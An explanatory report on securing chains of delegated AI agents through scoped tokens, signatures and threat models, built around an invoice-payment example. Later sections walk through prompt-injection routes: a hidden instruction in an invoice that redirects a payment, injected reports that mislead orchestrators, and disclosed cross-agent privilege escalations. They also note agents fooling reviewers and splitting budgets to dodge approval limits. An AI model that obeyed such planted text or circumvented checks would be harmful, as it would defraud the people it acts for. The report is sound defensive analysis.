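# Threat models for delegated AI agents: how one agent in a chain is compromised, and what credentials and signatures can do about it

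## How authority passes along a chain of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads a task and selects an action, then ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which selects the next action. An agent can open a mailbox, change a database or move money, and for each of these it needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that another computer accepts as proof of permission.

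Many agents hand work to other agents. An orchestrator divides a task among sub-agents, which call tool servers, programs that offer a model functions such as "search these files" or "make a payment". The person who set the task, the agents and the tool servers form a delegation chain, along which the task and the authority for it pass. A link is one agent or tool server in that chain, together with the handover that gave it its authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from simply splitting up a task, because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility. An attacker who gains control of a link, whether through planted text, tampered software or inside access, can use whatever authority the link holds at that moment.

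### The invoice run

Alice keeps the books at a small company. At the end of the month, she asks an orchestrator to pay the supplier invoices. The orchestrator delegates the reading to an invoice agent, which opens the invoice mailbox and returns a list of suppliers, amounts, account numbers and due dates. The orchestrator delegates the paying to a payment agent, which calls the bank's tool server and may pay at most 5,000 euros at a time. Tomašev and colleagues count financial trades among the irreversible tasks that need stricter controls than tasks like drafting an email. A bank transfer to the wrong account is, in practice, almost as hard to reverse.

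The invoice agent needs access to the mailbox, the payment agent needs access to the bank, and the orchestrator has to prove to the payment agent that it is allowed to assign work. An O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a token format for agents, uses a nearly identical trio (a payer, a bookkeeper agent and a banking agent) to argue that only the banking agent should hold banking authority. The bookkeeper agent needs only proof that the request came from an authorized payer.

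### One token for the whole chain

The easiest way to give the agents in this chain access goes against that advice. Alice signs in once, and the orchestrator receives a single token that covers both the mailbox and the bank account, then copies it to both sub-agents. This is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it.

This arrangement causes no problems in normal use, which is much of its appeal, but it gives the invoice agent, whose job is to open attachments from strangers, a token that can move money. The bank also logs every payment under Alice's name, whichever agent made it.

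Common software leaves the door open to this. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, all three of them frameworks for building multi-agent systems. None of the three, in its default configuration, stops a hijacked agent from calling tools outside its task. (None claims to be an authorization system either, as the authors concede.)

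They also simulated the effect on the blast radius, meaning everything a compromised link can reach with the authority it holds. In 2,000 random delegations across a synthetic environment of 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent with the shared token could reach all 8,100 every time, while one with a token limited to its sub-task could reach 1.5 on average. They work for VotalAI, which sells software for this problem, and their setup nearly guaranteed the ratio, since they chose the size of the environment and gave the shared token access to all of it. How reach scales is more informative than the ratio, because a shared token's reach grows with every system the company connects, while a narrow token's reach grows only with the task.

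Another shortcut is to give the sub-agent no token. In one case from the O'Reilly article, a finance assistant with access to customer transactions asks a summarization agent to summarize some of them. The summarization agent now works on customer records, although no access rule covers that agent. People take similar shortcuts. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, reported in August 2026 that users were oversharing their own credentials with their agents.

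### A new token at each step

The alternative is to give each agent in the chain its own token, valid only for its part of the job. A program called an authorization server issues each token after checking who is asking and what the person behind the request has allowed.

The authorization server signs each token with a private key that only it holds. The digital signature is a value computed from the token's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can use it to confirm that this server issued the token and that nobody has changed it since. An agent therefore cannot raise a limit of 5,000 to 50,000 without invalidating the signature, and the bank can check the token without having taken part in any earlier step. The signed contents include an expiry time, after which servers refuse the token, and an audience, which names the server that should accept it.

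A person can sign in with a password or a passkey, but a running program needs a cryptographic identity called a workload identity. The platform hosting the program issues this identity after checking, for instance, which machine the program runs on. SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities, and its companion software, SPIRE, renews them automatically. An authorization server can make a token holder-bound by tying it to a workload identity, so that a thief who copies the token must also prove that they are the payment agent to use it.

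Token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, means trading one token for another at an authorization server. The orchestrator sends the server the token it received when Alice signed in and requests one that the payment agent can use at the bank. The new token still stands for Alice, but a field named "act", for actor, identifies the payment agent, with the orchestrator nested inside as the previous actor. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that this field names the agents without stating limits on their authority, and that only the authorization server writes it, so they propose a signed record for every handover.

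Under a further rule called attenuation, an agent can narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. For example, the payment agent could pass on the right to pay 200 euros to one supplier, but not the right to pay 6,000 euros to anyone. The authorization server can enforce this rule whenever it exchanges a token. Some token formats, including macaroons and Biscuit, build the rule in by letting any holder add restrictions but not remove them.

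All this takes little computing time. On a laptop, Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 5.4 microseconds for an exchange and 2.6 for a check. A real exchange also adds a trip across the network, but a single call to a language model takes hundreds of milliseconds or more. Documentation is probably the bigger obstacle, because somebody has to write down what each agent is for. According to the O'Reilly article, most teams have not even documented which of their agents call which others.

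### The protocols in use

In late 2026, a chain like Alice's would probably use some combination of OAuth, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). OAuth, the oldest of the three, is the web standard that lets a person authorize one program to act for them in another without handing over a password. It supplies the tokens and the authorization server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), MCP connects agents to tools and A2A connects agents to each other.

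The current MCP revision dates from 28 July 2026. Its authorization rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), build on a draft of OAuth 2.1. A client must name the tool server it wants a token for, and the tool server must reject any token issued for another audience. However, authorization is optional, and tool servers that run as local processes should take their credentials from their environment instead.

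A2A began at Google in April 2025 and reached version 1.0 in March 2026. According to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), the stable version was 1.0.1 by November, and 1.1 was a release candidate. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills and address and how callers can authenticate. Since version 1.0, the publisher can sign the card.

Neither MCP nor A2A narrows authority as it passes from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi find that MCP's rules do not provide for this narrowing or for a record of which agent delegated to which. A2A lets agents find each other and exchange tasks, but the O'Reilly article notes that it does not establish whether a given action legitimately derives from an earlier instruction. A company that wants a narrower token at each handover has to build that feature itself, and official guidance is still at an early stage.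 NIST collected around 650 responses to a concept paper on the subject in 2026 and, Biometric Update reports, is now looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents and establishing delegation.

### One payment, handover by handover

Suppose that Alice's company has built it. One of the month's invoices is for 3,200 euros, from a paper supplier. The company runs an authorization server, and the bank has agreed to accept its tokens. (If the bank insisted on its own authorization server, a further exchange would have to carry Alice's approval across.) For this job the server issues the following tokens, with lifetimes chosen for illustration:

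| | Orchestrator | Invoice agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for | Alice | Alice, via the orchestrator | Alice, via the orchestrator |
| Audience | authorization server | mail server | bank's tool server |
| Permits | delegating the two sub-tasks | reading the invoice mailbox | payments up to 5,000 euros each |
| Lifetime | 1 hour | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Alice logs in and approves the job in her browser. The authorization server checks her login, records the approval and issues the orchestrator's token. This token has to cover both reading and paying, because under attenuation tokens further down the chain cannot carry permissions that this one lacks. But the bank is not the token's audience, so the orchestrator cannot use it to pay directly.

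To have the mailbox read, the orchestrator exchanges its token for one issued for the invoice agent. The invoice agent presents that token to the mail server, which checks the signature, expiry, audience and permission, and logs which agent opened the mailbox and on whose behalf. The invoice agent then returns a line of text with the supplier, amount, account number and due date, but the token can't be used to check whether those details are true.

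The orchestrator now fetches the payment agent's Agent Card and verifies its signature. It makes a second token exchange, proves its own workload identity to the payment agent, and sends a task (pay 3,200 euros to this account) with the new token. A2A 1.0 requires an authorization check on every operation (AGNTCY, *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, 2026), so the payment agent's software first confirms that this caller may give it work, then records the task under an identifier. After that, the orchestrator sees only what the payment agent returns, not its reasoning or tool calls.

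The payment agent sends its token to the bank's tool server with the payment request, as MCP requires for every web request. The tool server checks the token's signature, expiry time and audience, and compares the payment amount, 3,200, with the limit. It logs the payment with all the names in the token, which are Alice, the orchestrator and the payment agent. To call the bank's core payment system, the tool server needs another credential, because the payment agent's token is valid only at the tool server.

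An invoice for 7,400 euros would stop here. When a token lacks a permission, MCP's standard response lists what is missing so that the client can request a broader token. In A2A, the payment agent can set the task's state to AUTH_REQUIRED, which pauses it until the orchestrator supplies new credentials. Neither method should extend authority beyond what Alice originally approved unless she gives a new approval. The draft by Liu and colleagues includes a step where the authorization server pauses an exchange until the user has reviewed it.

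### Where the checks sit

How well the 5,000-euro limit holds depends on where it is enforced. If it is only a sentence in the payment agent's instructions, an attacker who controls the model's output can get around it. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore put every decision in an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. In the invoice run, the bank's tool server is an enforcement point, and the company could add its own gateway between the payment agent and the bank.

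An enforcement point can check only what it can read. An OAuth permission is normally a short label such as "files:read", with no natural place for an amount, so the limit has to be in the bank's settings for this agent or in a structured policy inside the token. Liu and colleagues allow for such a policy, and their example permits only an inventory check on one particular item. The July revision of MCP also puts the name of the requested tool in a header of each web request. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that this lets gateways authorize calls without opening the message body. A gateway that reads only the tool's name can block all payments or none, so it also needs the amount to apply the limit. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a way to copy a tool's parameters into headers.

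Even when an enforcement point has the right amount to check, it can approve a payment that Alice never wanted. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term comes from a case that Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file in that directory. The compiler used its own permission instead of the user's and overwrote the billing records.

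The payment agent is the deputy in the invoice run. If the account number on the list belongs to a thief, the bank's tool server still makes the payment, because the token is valid and 3,200 euros is under the limit.

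## How designers model a compromised link

Whether the payment to the thief counts as a failure of the company's defences depends on what the company built them to prevent. Security designers write this down in a threat model, which lists the assets to protect, the attacker's powers, the components the defence relies on and the goals the defence must meet. It also lists exclusions, which are attacks the designers leave to somebody else.

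Designers call a component "trusted" if the system's security guarantee fails when that component fails, whether or not the component deserves trust. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, treat a language model's output as untrusted code but list the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its system prompt (its standing instructions) among the trusted components. These positions are compatible. A stranger's email can change the output, so other software has to check it, whereas somebody who can alter the weights or the system prompt has already bypassed much of the defence.

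### A threat model for the invoice run

The main assets in Alice's chain are the money in the bank account, the contents of the mailbox, and the agents' tokens and keys. The log is also an asset, because nobody can establish who was responsible for a payment without an intact audit trail (Muruaga, 2026, *Bounded Agents*).

Anyone can email the company an invoice, so the attacker can send the invoice agent any text. Suppose the attacker can also take over one of the three agents completely. Muruaga adds two powers that suit this chain, testing which requests succeed and keeping control until the session (one run of the job) ends.

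The company has to trust the authorization server, the platform that issues workload identities, the mail server and the log. It also has to trust the bank's tool server, even though that server is itself a link in the chain and could be compromised. Muruaga's threat model includes a compromised tool server, because a separate gateway does the checking in that design. In Alice's chain, the bank's tool server checks the 5,000-euro limit and also holds the credential for the bank's core payment system. An attacker who controlled the server could ignore the limit, and a gateway in front of it wouldn't prevent that. The company can accept this risk or ask the bank to check the limit again in a system behind the tool server.

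The goals are that only the payment agent can pay, no payment exceeds 5,000 euros, a stolen token is useless to the thief, and every payment traces back to Alice's approval. These goals limit each payment but not the total. An attacker who got the payment agent to send 5,000 euros every ten seconds would move 300,000 euros before the agent's ten-minute token expired, without violating any of the goals, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

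The goals also don't specify whose account receives the money. The company could add "pay only accounts to which we owe money", but the bank's tool server can't check that without a list of suppliers and their account numbers. If it has no such list, payments to the wrong account belong among the exclusions, so that everyone can see the gap.

Some exclusions are routine, such as assuming that the attacker can't forge signatures without the key. The company might also leave out attacks that only stop invoices from being paid. Muruaga's exclusion of attackers who operate across sessions deserves more thought, because Alice's job runs every month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes memory poisoning, in which an agent reads a document and stores its contents in memory as fact. If the invoice agent stores suppliers' account numbers between runs, a false invoice in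 September could redirect a genuine payment in October.

### What the published models assume

Published threat models differ most in how much of the chain the attacker controls. Muruaga's baseline assumes that an attacker can fully compromise any single principal, which can be a sub-agent, a tool server or the orchestrator. Dantuluri and Sundi go further in one respect by letting the attacker write the output of every model in the chain. Their attacker can also replay network traffic and steal a credential from an agent or tool. They argue that a defence must not depend on the model resisting manipulation.

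*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), which describes a protocol that ties each action to one approved request, models the most powerful attacker. This attacker controls the planning agent and all its sub-agents, and may also hold the ordinary credentials of a legitimately signed-in participant. The attacker can crash processes, race one request against another and tamper with ordinary logs.

Tong and colleagues can concede so much because their agents have no direct route to the outside service. A separate adapter holds the credential for that service and compares each request with what the user approved. The guarantee therefore requires every route to the service to pass through the adapter or an equivalent check. Their prototype verifies the routes someone has listed but doesn't search for missing ones. At Alice's company, an administrator's forgotten key to the bank would provide a route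 around the adapter.

Two other models protect the record of who delegated what and leave permissions to other systems. In *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), a signed token carries the person's approval and a list of the handovers made under it. The assumed attacker can plant text, intercept and replay tokens, and try to insert false handovers, but does not have the issuer's private key. Dalugoda treats theft of that key as an operational problem rather than a fault in the protocol.

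Threat models often exclude the theft of a signing key, since no signature scheme is secure once its key is stolen. The exclusion leaves more attacks uncovered than usual in HDP, because version 0.1 signs every handover with the issuer's key. Anyone who stole that key could forge Alice's approval and every handover after it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the agents in version 0.2.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) covers the case that HDP leaves out, in which an attacker may steal the signing key of one deployer, the service that hosts an agent. Each deployer controls its own key. Suppose one company hosts Alice's orchestrator and another hosts the payment agent. A thief with the second company's key could try to claim that the orchestrator had delegated a payment. If a valid handover needs both companies' signatures, the claim fails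 unless the thief has both keys.

Even with this concession, Liu and Yu assume that the software using the key signs exactly what the agent released. But an attacker who can read a key from a machine can often alter the software on it too.

| | Attacker may control | Must stay sound | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muruaga | what agents read; any one link | identity provider, policy, gateway, approval service, log | poor choices within the permitted scope; attacks across sessions |
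| Dantuluri and Sundi | every model's output; network traffic; stolen credentials | authorization server, enforcement points, workload identities | broken cryptography; compromised infrastructure |
| Tong and colleagues | all agents; one participant's ordinary credentials | approval screen, authorization records, adapter that holds the credential | unlisted routes; denial of service; working out what the user meant |
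| Dalugoda | what agents read; tokens in transit | issuer's key; the way a session starts | theft of the issuer's key; whether actions fit the approval |
| Liu and Yu | agents, tools and network; one deployer's key | signing software, register of keys, verifier | theft of both keys; preventing prompt injection |

Muruaga excludes the thief's invoice because the payment agent is making a bad choice within its permitted scope. Dantuluri and Sundi include the confused deputy among their four adversaries, but their stated goal is to keep a hijacked agent from exceeding the authority delegated to it. A payment of 3,200 euros doesn't exceed the payment agent's authority unless the delegation also names the payee.

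The adapter in Tong and colleagues' design would stop the theft if an agent changed the account number after Alice had approved the exact payment. In their running example, it catches a compromised agent that swaps the recipient of an approved reimbursement email just before the email is sent. The adapter would not stop the theft if Alice had approved a list that already contained the thief's number, because the request would match what she approved. Under HDP or the scheme of Liu and Yu, the company would get an accurate, signed record of the theft. When designers report that they blocked every attack, the claim covers only attacks that violate the security goals they set.

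*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists insiders with elevated authority among the adversaries, but places the component that makes policy decisions inside the trust boundary. The model therefore covers an employee who misuses their own permissions, but not one who takes over that component.

### Three levels of attacker control

The word "compromised" covers attackers with very different amounts of control, and a defence that stops one can be useless against another. It helps to separate three levels of control, which are this report's own classification and not a published standard.

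At the lowest level of compromise, the attacker steers the model into writing the messages and tool requests the attacker wants, while ordinary software still attaches the token and sends the requests. The attacker can have a payment agent request a transfer of 5,000 euros to any account. As long as the software keeps the token out of the text the model reads, the attacker can't copy it and use it from another computer.

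At the middle level, the attacker runs code with the same permissions as the agent's own software, including use of its keys. This code can read the token, request another, sign messages in the agent's name and skip any check that runs inside the agent. A holder-bound token offers less protection at this level because the code can also use the agent's workload identity. When Dantuluri and Sundi gave their attacker the victim's identity along with a stolen token, the token worked. The bank's tool server still refuses payments above 5,000 euros because that check runs on another machine.

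At the highest level, the attacker changes the configuration, the policy or the way the company issues credentials. They could raise the limit to 50,000 euros, register a fourth agent with access to the bank, or make the authorization server issue any token. Every signature would verify and every check would pass, because the attacker has changed the rules that the checks apply.

Each of the three causes of compromise usually gives the attacker a particular level of control. Prompt injection normally lets the attacker only steer the agent's output. The main exception is an agent that can run code. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a coding assistant whose user asks it to set up a popular software project. The project's README file contains an instruction to download and run a program. If the assistant follows it, the attacker's code runs on the assistant's machine, which may also hold its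 keys. If an agent can edit its own settings, an attacker can even use planted text to change the agent's rules.

Supply-chain compromise usually lets an attacker run code where the agent's keys are kept, because a tampered package runs with the agent's permissions. But a model trained to misbehave can do harm only through its output, and so can a skill (an add-on that teaches an agent a task) that contains only written instructions. An attacker who tampers with a tool server on another machine controls what the server returns to the agent and any credentials the agent sends it. If the tampered package is in the authorization server, the attacker can change the authorization rules.

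Insiders often start at the highest level, since administrators change policies and issue credentials as part of their job, but many insiders have less access. A developer who can log in to the payment agent's machine can run code where its keys are kept. A clerk who can only forward invoices to the mailbox has little more power than an outsider with an email account.

Muruaga's attacker takes over a whole link, which should include running code in the same environment as its keys. In the experiment, however, Muruaga simulates the takeover by inserting a malicious tool request after the agent's first legitimate one. This covers an attacker who steers the agent's output, but not one who reads the agent's token and tries to use it elsewhere.

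None of the five models includes a guarantee against an attacker who changes the rules, a gap that is hard to avoid because a system has to take its rules from somewhere. Some designers explain more fully than others what happens when a trusted part fails. Tong and colleagues go through the parts of AID-Guard one by one. An attacker who steals the key that confirms a user's presence can fake that confirmation but can't forge the user's original approval. An attacker who takes over the gateway defeats the main guarantee. This analysis is more useful to a company deciding which machines to guard most closely than simply ruling such attacks out of scope.

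### One compromised link or several

Alice's threat model, like Muruaga's baseline, lets the attacker take over only one link. This is a good starting point because it is the simplest case in which the attacker is already inside the chain. It also leaves the other links honest, and a designer can't prove any guarantee if the attacker controls everything.

Modeling one compromised agent at a time also shows what an attacker gains from each. The invoice agent can read the mailbox and report a false account number. The payment agent can send money up to its limit but can't open the mailbox. The orchestrator can assign both jobs and put false details in either. Comparing these cases helps a designer decide which token to narrow first. A model that assumes all three agents are compromised at once shows only their combined permissions, not which link mattered.

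Liu and Yu compare three ways of signing a delegation record. All three expose a forged history when no key has been stolen, and all three accept one when a thief has the keys of both companies involved in a handover. The designs differ only when the thief has just one of those keys, so a designer who skipped that case would have no reason to prefer one design to another.

A compromise would rarely be limited to one link, because links in real chains share software and administrators. Alice's three agents probably use the same language model and agent framework, and one administrator probably manages all of them. If an attacker tampered with a release of the framework, the attacker's code would get into all three agents when the company installed it. A thief with the administrator's password could reach all three without tampering with anything.

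Having several agents check a decision offers less protection when they share a model. Standard methods for fault tolerance let a group of at least 3f + 1 machines keep working when f of them are faulty, so four machines can tolerate one fault. This helps only if the machines rarely fail together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several language models check the same decision, rejects that assumption for models of the same family, since one weakness in training or in a shared prompt can make them all fail identically.

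A planted text is much more likely to fool two agents if their failures are correlated. Suppose that it fools each agent with probability p, and that the correlation between their failures is ρ. The probability that it fools both is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 1 percent, both agents fail in 1 case out of 10,000 when their failures are independent, and in about 1 case out of 200 when the correlation is 0.5. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody knows the right correlation for Alice's agents. Using models from different companies should lower it, but *Semantic Quorum Assurance* warns that the models may have learned from the same sources, which would keep it above zero.

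One compromised agent can also compromise others. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), sub-agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. A compromised agent can pass on malicious instructions in its normal messages, so the attacker needs no access to the channels between agents. The survey cites an experiment in which one doctored image, given to a single agent, spread to more than a million others.

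Alice's chain is far smaller, and its messages are mostly supplier names and amounts, which leaves less room for hidden instructions. But an attack could still reach the payment agent, because the invoice agent reads the attacker's text and reports to the orchestrator, which writes the payment agent's task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same risk in chains generally. A compromise can reach agents that never saw the original attack because each agent trusts the previous one's output.

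The damage from a second compromise depends on where the defence is enforced. Muruaga concludes that even with two or more compromised links, the limit on each link's reach still holds, because a gateway outside the agents enforces it. The remaining risk is attackers who spread their steps over several sessions. In Alice's chain, an attacker who steered both the invoice agent and the payment agent could read the mailbox and make payments within the limit, which is all that the two tokens together allow.

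Defences that need a second link to be honest fare much worse. Examples include Liu and Yu's double signature and the use of a reviewer, an extra agent that checks the work of the others. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a malicious sub-agent can plant instructions in its own output to fool the AI reviewer that is supposed to catch the compromise.

Limits set for each agent can also fail, even when every agent stays within its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of two procurement agents that learn to split a budget so that neither exceeds its approval threshold. Two payment agents at Alice's company could similarly pay the 7,400-euro invoice in two payments of 3,700 euros, without requesting her approval. The enforcement point has to check the agents' combined spending against the limit.

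Some designers weaken the assumption instead of dropping it. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for US federal agencies, assumes that at least one agent in any chain is honest. This assumption still holds if two of Alice's three agents are compromised, but an honest invoice agent does little to protect her if the payment agent is under attack. The design also relies on a central delegation service. Prompt injection can't compromise this service because it is ordinary software with no language model, but a tampered package or a dishonest administrator could.

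A better approach for Alice's company is to model the compromise of one thing that several links share. The company would list every model, package, key and administrator, note which links depend on each, and assume that all of those links fail together. If one administrator manages the three agents and the authorization server, that administrator is a single point of failure for the whole chain, however narrow its tokens are. The assumption that only one link is compromised is most realistic for prompt injection, mainly at the start of an attack, because planted text has to enter the chain through an agent that reads it.

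## Prompt injection: the attacker steers an agent without holding its keys

Of the three causes of compromise, prompt injection requires the least from the attacker. To steal from Alice's company this way, a thief needs only an email account and a convincing PDF.

### From a planted sentence to a payment

The thief copies the layout of the paper supplier's 3,200-euro invoice. In small grey type, the thief adds that the supplier has a new bank account and that any software reading the document must give the new number in its summary. The mail server accepts the message like any other invoice.

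At the end of the month, the invoice agent's software presents its token and downloads the mail. It adds the invoice's text to the model's input, after the system prompt and the orchestrator's task. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to ignore commands inside documents, but the model still processes everything as one sequence of text. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security, traces the weakness to this mixing of instructions and data. Conventional computers separate data from program code, but in an agent, natural language serves as the data, the program and the messages between agents.

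If the injection works, the invoice agent returns a line with the supplier's name, the amount, the thief's account number and the due date. The line doesn't include the grey text, so the orchestrator receives what looks like an ordinary result from its own sub-agent. It delegates the payment as it would for a genuine invoice, and the payment agent's request to send the thief 3,200 euros passes every check at the bank's tool server.

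The thief never held a token, guessed a password or connected to the company's systems. Each agent used its own credential for its own job, so every signature verifies and the log is accurate. A narrower token for the invoice agent wouldn't have helped, because its token already couldn't move money. The thief reached the bank through the token of the payment agent, which was two handovers away from the mailbox.

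The thief could also replace the command with a notice that the supplier has changed banks. Strictly speaking, this is ordinary invoice fraud, because the notice contains no instructions. It enters the chain by the same route and has the same effect, but models respond to it very differently.

### How influence travels up the chain

In the invoice run, Alice delegates authority down the chain, and each result that comes back up becomes part of the next model's input. The orchestrator, which can assign every job, therefore acts on text from the agent that reads strangers' mail.

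The earliest experiments on this kind of spread, in 2024, used text that copied itself from one agent to the next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) summarizes one in which such text led groups of agents running GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80 percent of the time.

Triedman and his co-authors showed that the injected text doesn't need to copy itself. In their simplest attack, a user asks an orchestrator to show the contents of a file. The file contains a fake error message saying that the file must be run before it can be read. The file-reading agent reports the error, and the orchestrator passes the file to an agent that runs code. A web version of the attack succeeded in 45 to 64 percent of trials, depending on the orchestrator, while standard injections aimed at a single agent almost never worked on the same systems.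 In some runs, one agent refused to write harmful code and another then wrote it. These rates are also out of date, since the models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. But the route still matters, in which the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a report from a trusted agent.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested a similar attack route on current models in two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They wrote 180 short fictional facts, such as who designed a certain device, and stored a genuine record of each among other files. They also planted forged records that contradicted the genuine ones. Most forgeries had two visible flaws. They were older than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record carried. The orchestrator searched the files itself in some runs, and in others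 it had to send a sub-agent, usually a cheaper model, and rely on the sub-agent's report.

The table gives the number of facts, out of 180, on which Claude Code switched from the right answer to the forged one. Opus 5 is the stronger model, and Haiku 4.5 is cheaper.

| Forged material | Opus 5 reads the files | Haiku 4.5 reads the files | Opus 5 delegates to Haiku 4.5 | Opus 5 delegates to Opus 5 |
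|---|---|---|---|---|
| An archivist's note that the record was misread | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Five forged documents of several kinds | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| A correction notice with both flaws | 31 | not run | 128 | not run |
| The same notice without the flaws | 175 | not run | 173 | not run |

Opus 5 made no errors when it delegated to another copy of itself, so delegation alone did no harm. The errors came from giving the reading to a weaker model, as a company would do to save money on Alice's invoice agent. The paper's title overstates the result, because the pair did much better than its weaker member. With five forged documents, the pair failed on 75 facts, while Haiku 4.5 alone failed on 136.

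Wang and Mannby also report that strong orchestrators working alone made only two harmful errors in 1,080 trials, but that count excludes the forgeries that fooled them. In Codex, the orchestrator accepted the flawed correction notice on its own in 172 of 180 trials. The bottom row of the table matters most for Alice, because a competent thief's invoice has no visible flaws. Even a strong model usually accepts a tidy notice that an earlier record was wrong, as many careful clerks would.

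A weak reader may do so much harm because it often leaves signs of forgery out of its report. When Opus 5 opened the five forged documents, it noted the missing reference line in all 180 runs. When Haiku 4.5 read them and reported to Opus 5, it mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180. Opus 5 accepted the forgery in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left this out, and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. This is only a correlation, and it did not hold for the archivist's note.

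A longer chain doesn't filter the error out. In a simulated chain, an attacker argued with a worker agent, which then reported its conclusion to an aggregator (an agent that combines other agents' results). When the worker was fooled, five aggregators repeated the error in 751 of 757 trials. They were never wrong when the worker was honest or when they received the original source along with the fooled worker's report.

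Opinions seem to pass from one agent to the next less reliably than facts. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) describes an experiment that used a coordinated set of genuine comments from the social network Threads to shift an agent's judgement. The shift shrank by 54 percent over two handovers when later agents saw only the previous agent's conclusion, and it shrank less when every agent saw the comments. An agent can reconsider an opinion but not an account number, so the invoice chain probably behaves more like the aggregators.

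Later agents did better with the original source in one experiment and without it in the other because the aggregators' source was the genuine record, whereas the attacker wrote the comments. For Alice's company, this favours giving the orchestrator the supplier's account number from the company's books instead of showing it the invoice again.

An orchestrator that believes a false report doesn't always act on it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of orchestrators that consult several sub-agents, the dangerous action occurred in 42.6 percent of the tasks where the orchestrator adopted an unsafe claim and in 12.2 percent of those where it didn't. An independent check cut the adoption of unsafe claims from 63.8 to 34.9 percent.

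### Two disclosed cases

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets, and its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni exploited this using an account that could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He planted instructions in the description of a new ticket. An administrator then asked a harmless agent, whose job was to categorize tickets, to process it. That agent couldn't carry out the instructions itself, so it recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket.

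The attack worked because the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the job. The low-privileged user never obtained those permissions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator.

ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that this was no bug in the AI, telling The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Agents on the same channel joined one team and became discoverable by default. Customers can separate them into small teams, and can require a person to approve each powerful action. (AppOmni also sells a monitoring product for this problem.)

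Many developers run two coding agents on the same files, and security researcher Johann Rehberger found a way for one to rewrite the other's settings. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, he describes planted text that steers GitHub Copilot into adding a malicious tool server to Claude Code's configuration. The next time the developer opens Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then alter Copilot's settings.

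An attack that begins by steering one model's output therefore ends with the attacker's code on a machine that may hold keys. After Rehberger's earlier reports, vendors had already closed part of this route by stopping agents from changing their own settings without permission. Willison (2025) pointed out in September 2025 that running more than one agent made the old exploit possible again. Microsoft did not consider Rehberger's demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix, but it did not rule out later improvements. In March 2026, Kaplan (2026) found in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that the technique still worked even as agents got better at protecting themselves.

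Both cases needed a second agent with powers that the first one lacked. Unsafe behaviour can also spread with less deliberate planning. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports on a two-week trial in which twenty researchers worked with, and sometimes against, agents that had email accounts and could run commands. The observed failures included unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another.

### How often injections succeed

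*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test, a competition on the Gray Swan Arena. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without leaving any sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

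The rules favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. But the agent had only one turn to go wrong, and attacks that the user would have noticed didn't count.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on copies of real websites with instructions hidden in them. The instructions diverted the agents in 25 percent of tasks on average, ranging from 13 percent for GPT-5 to 43 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to the page often doubled the rate. These figures are not comparable with the arena's, which count every failed draft by every participant.

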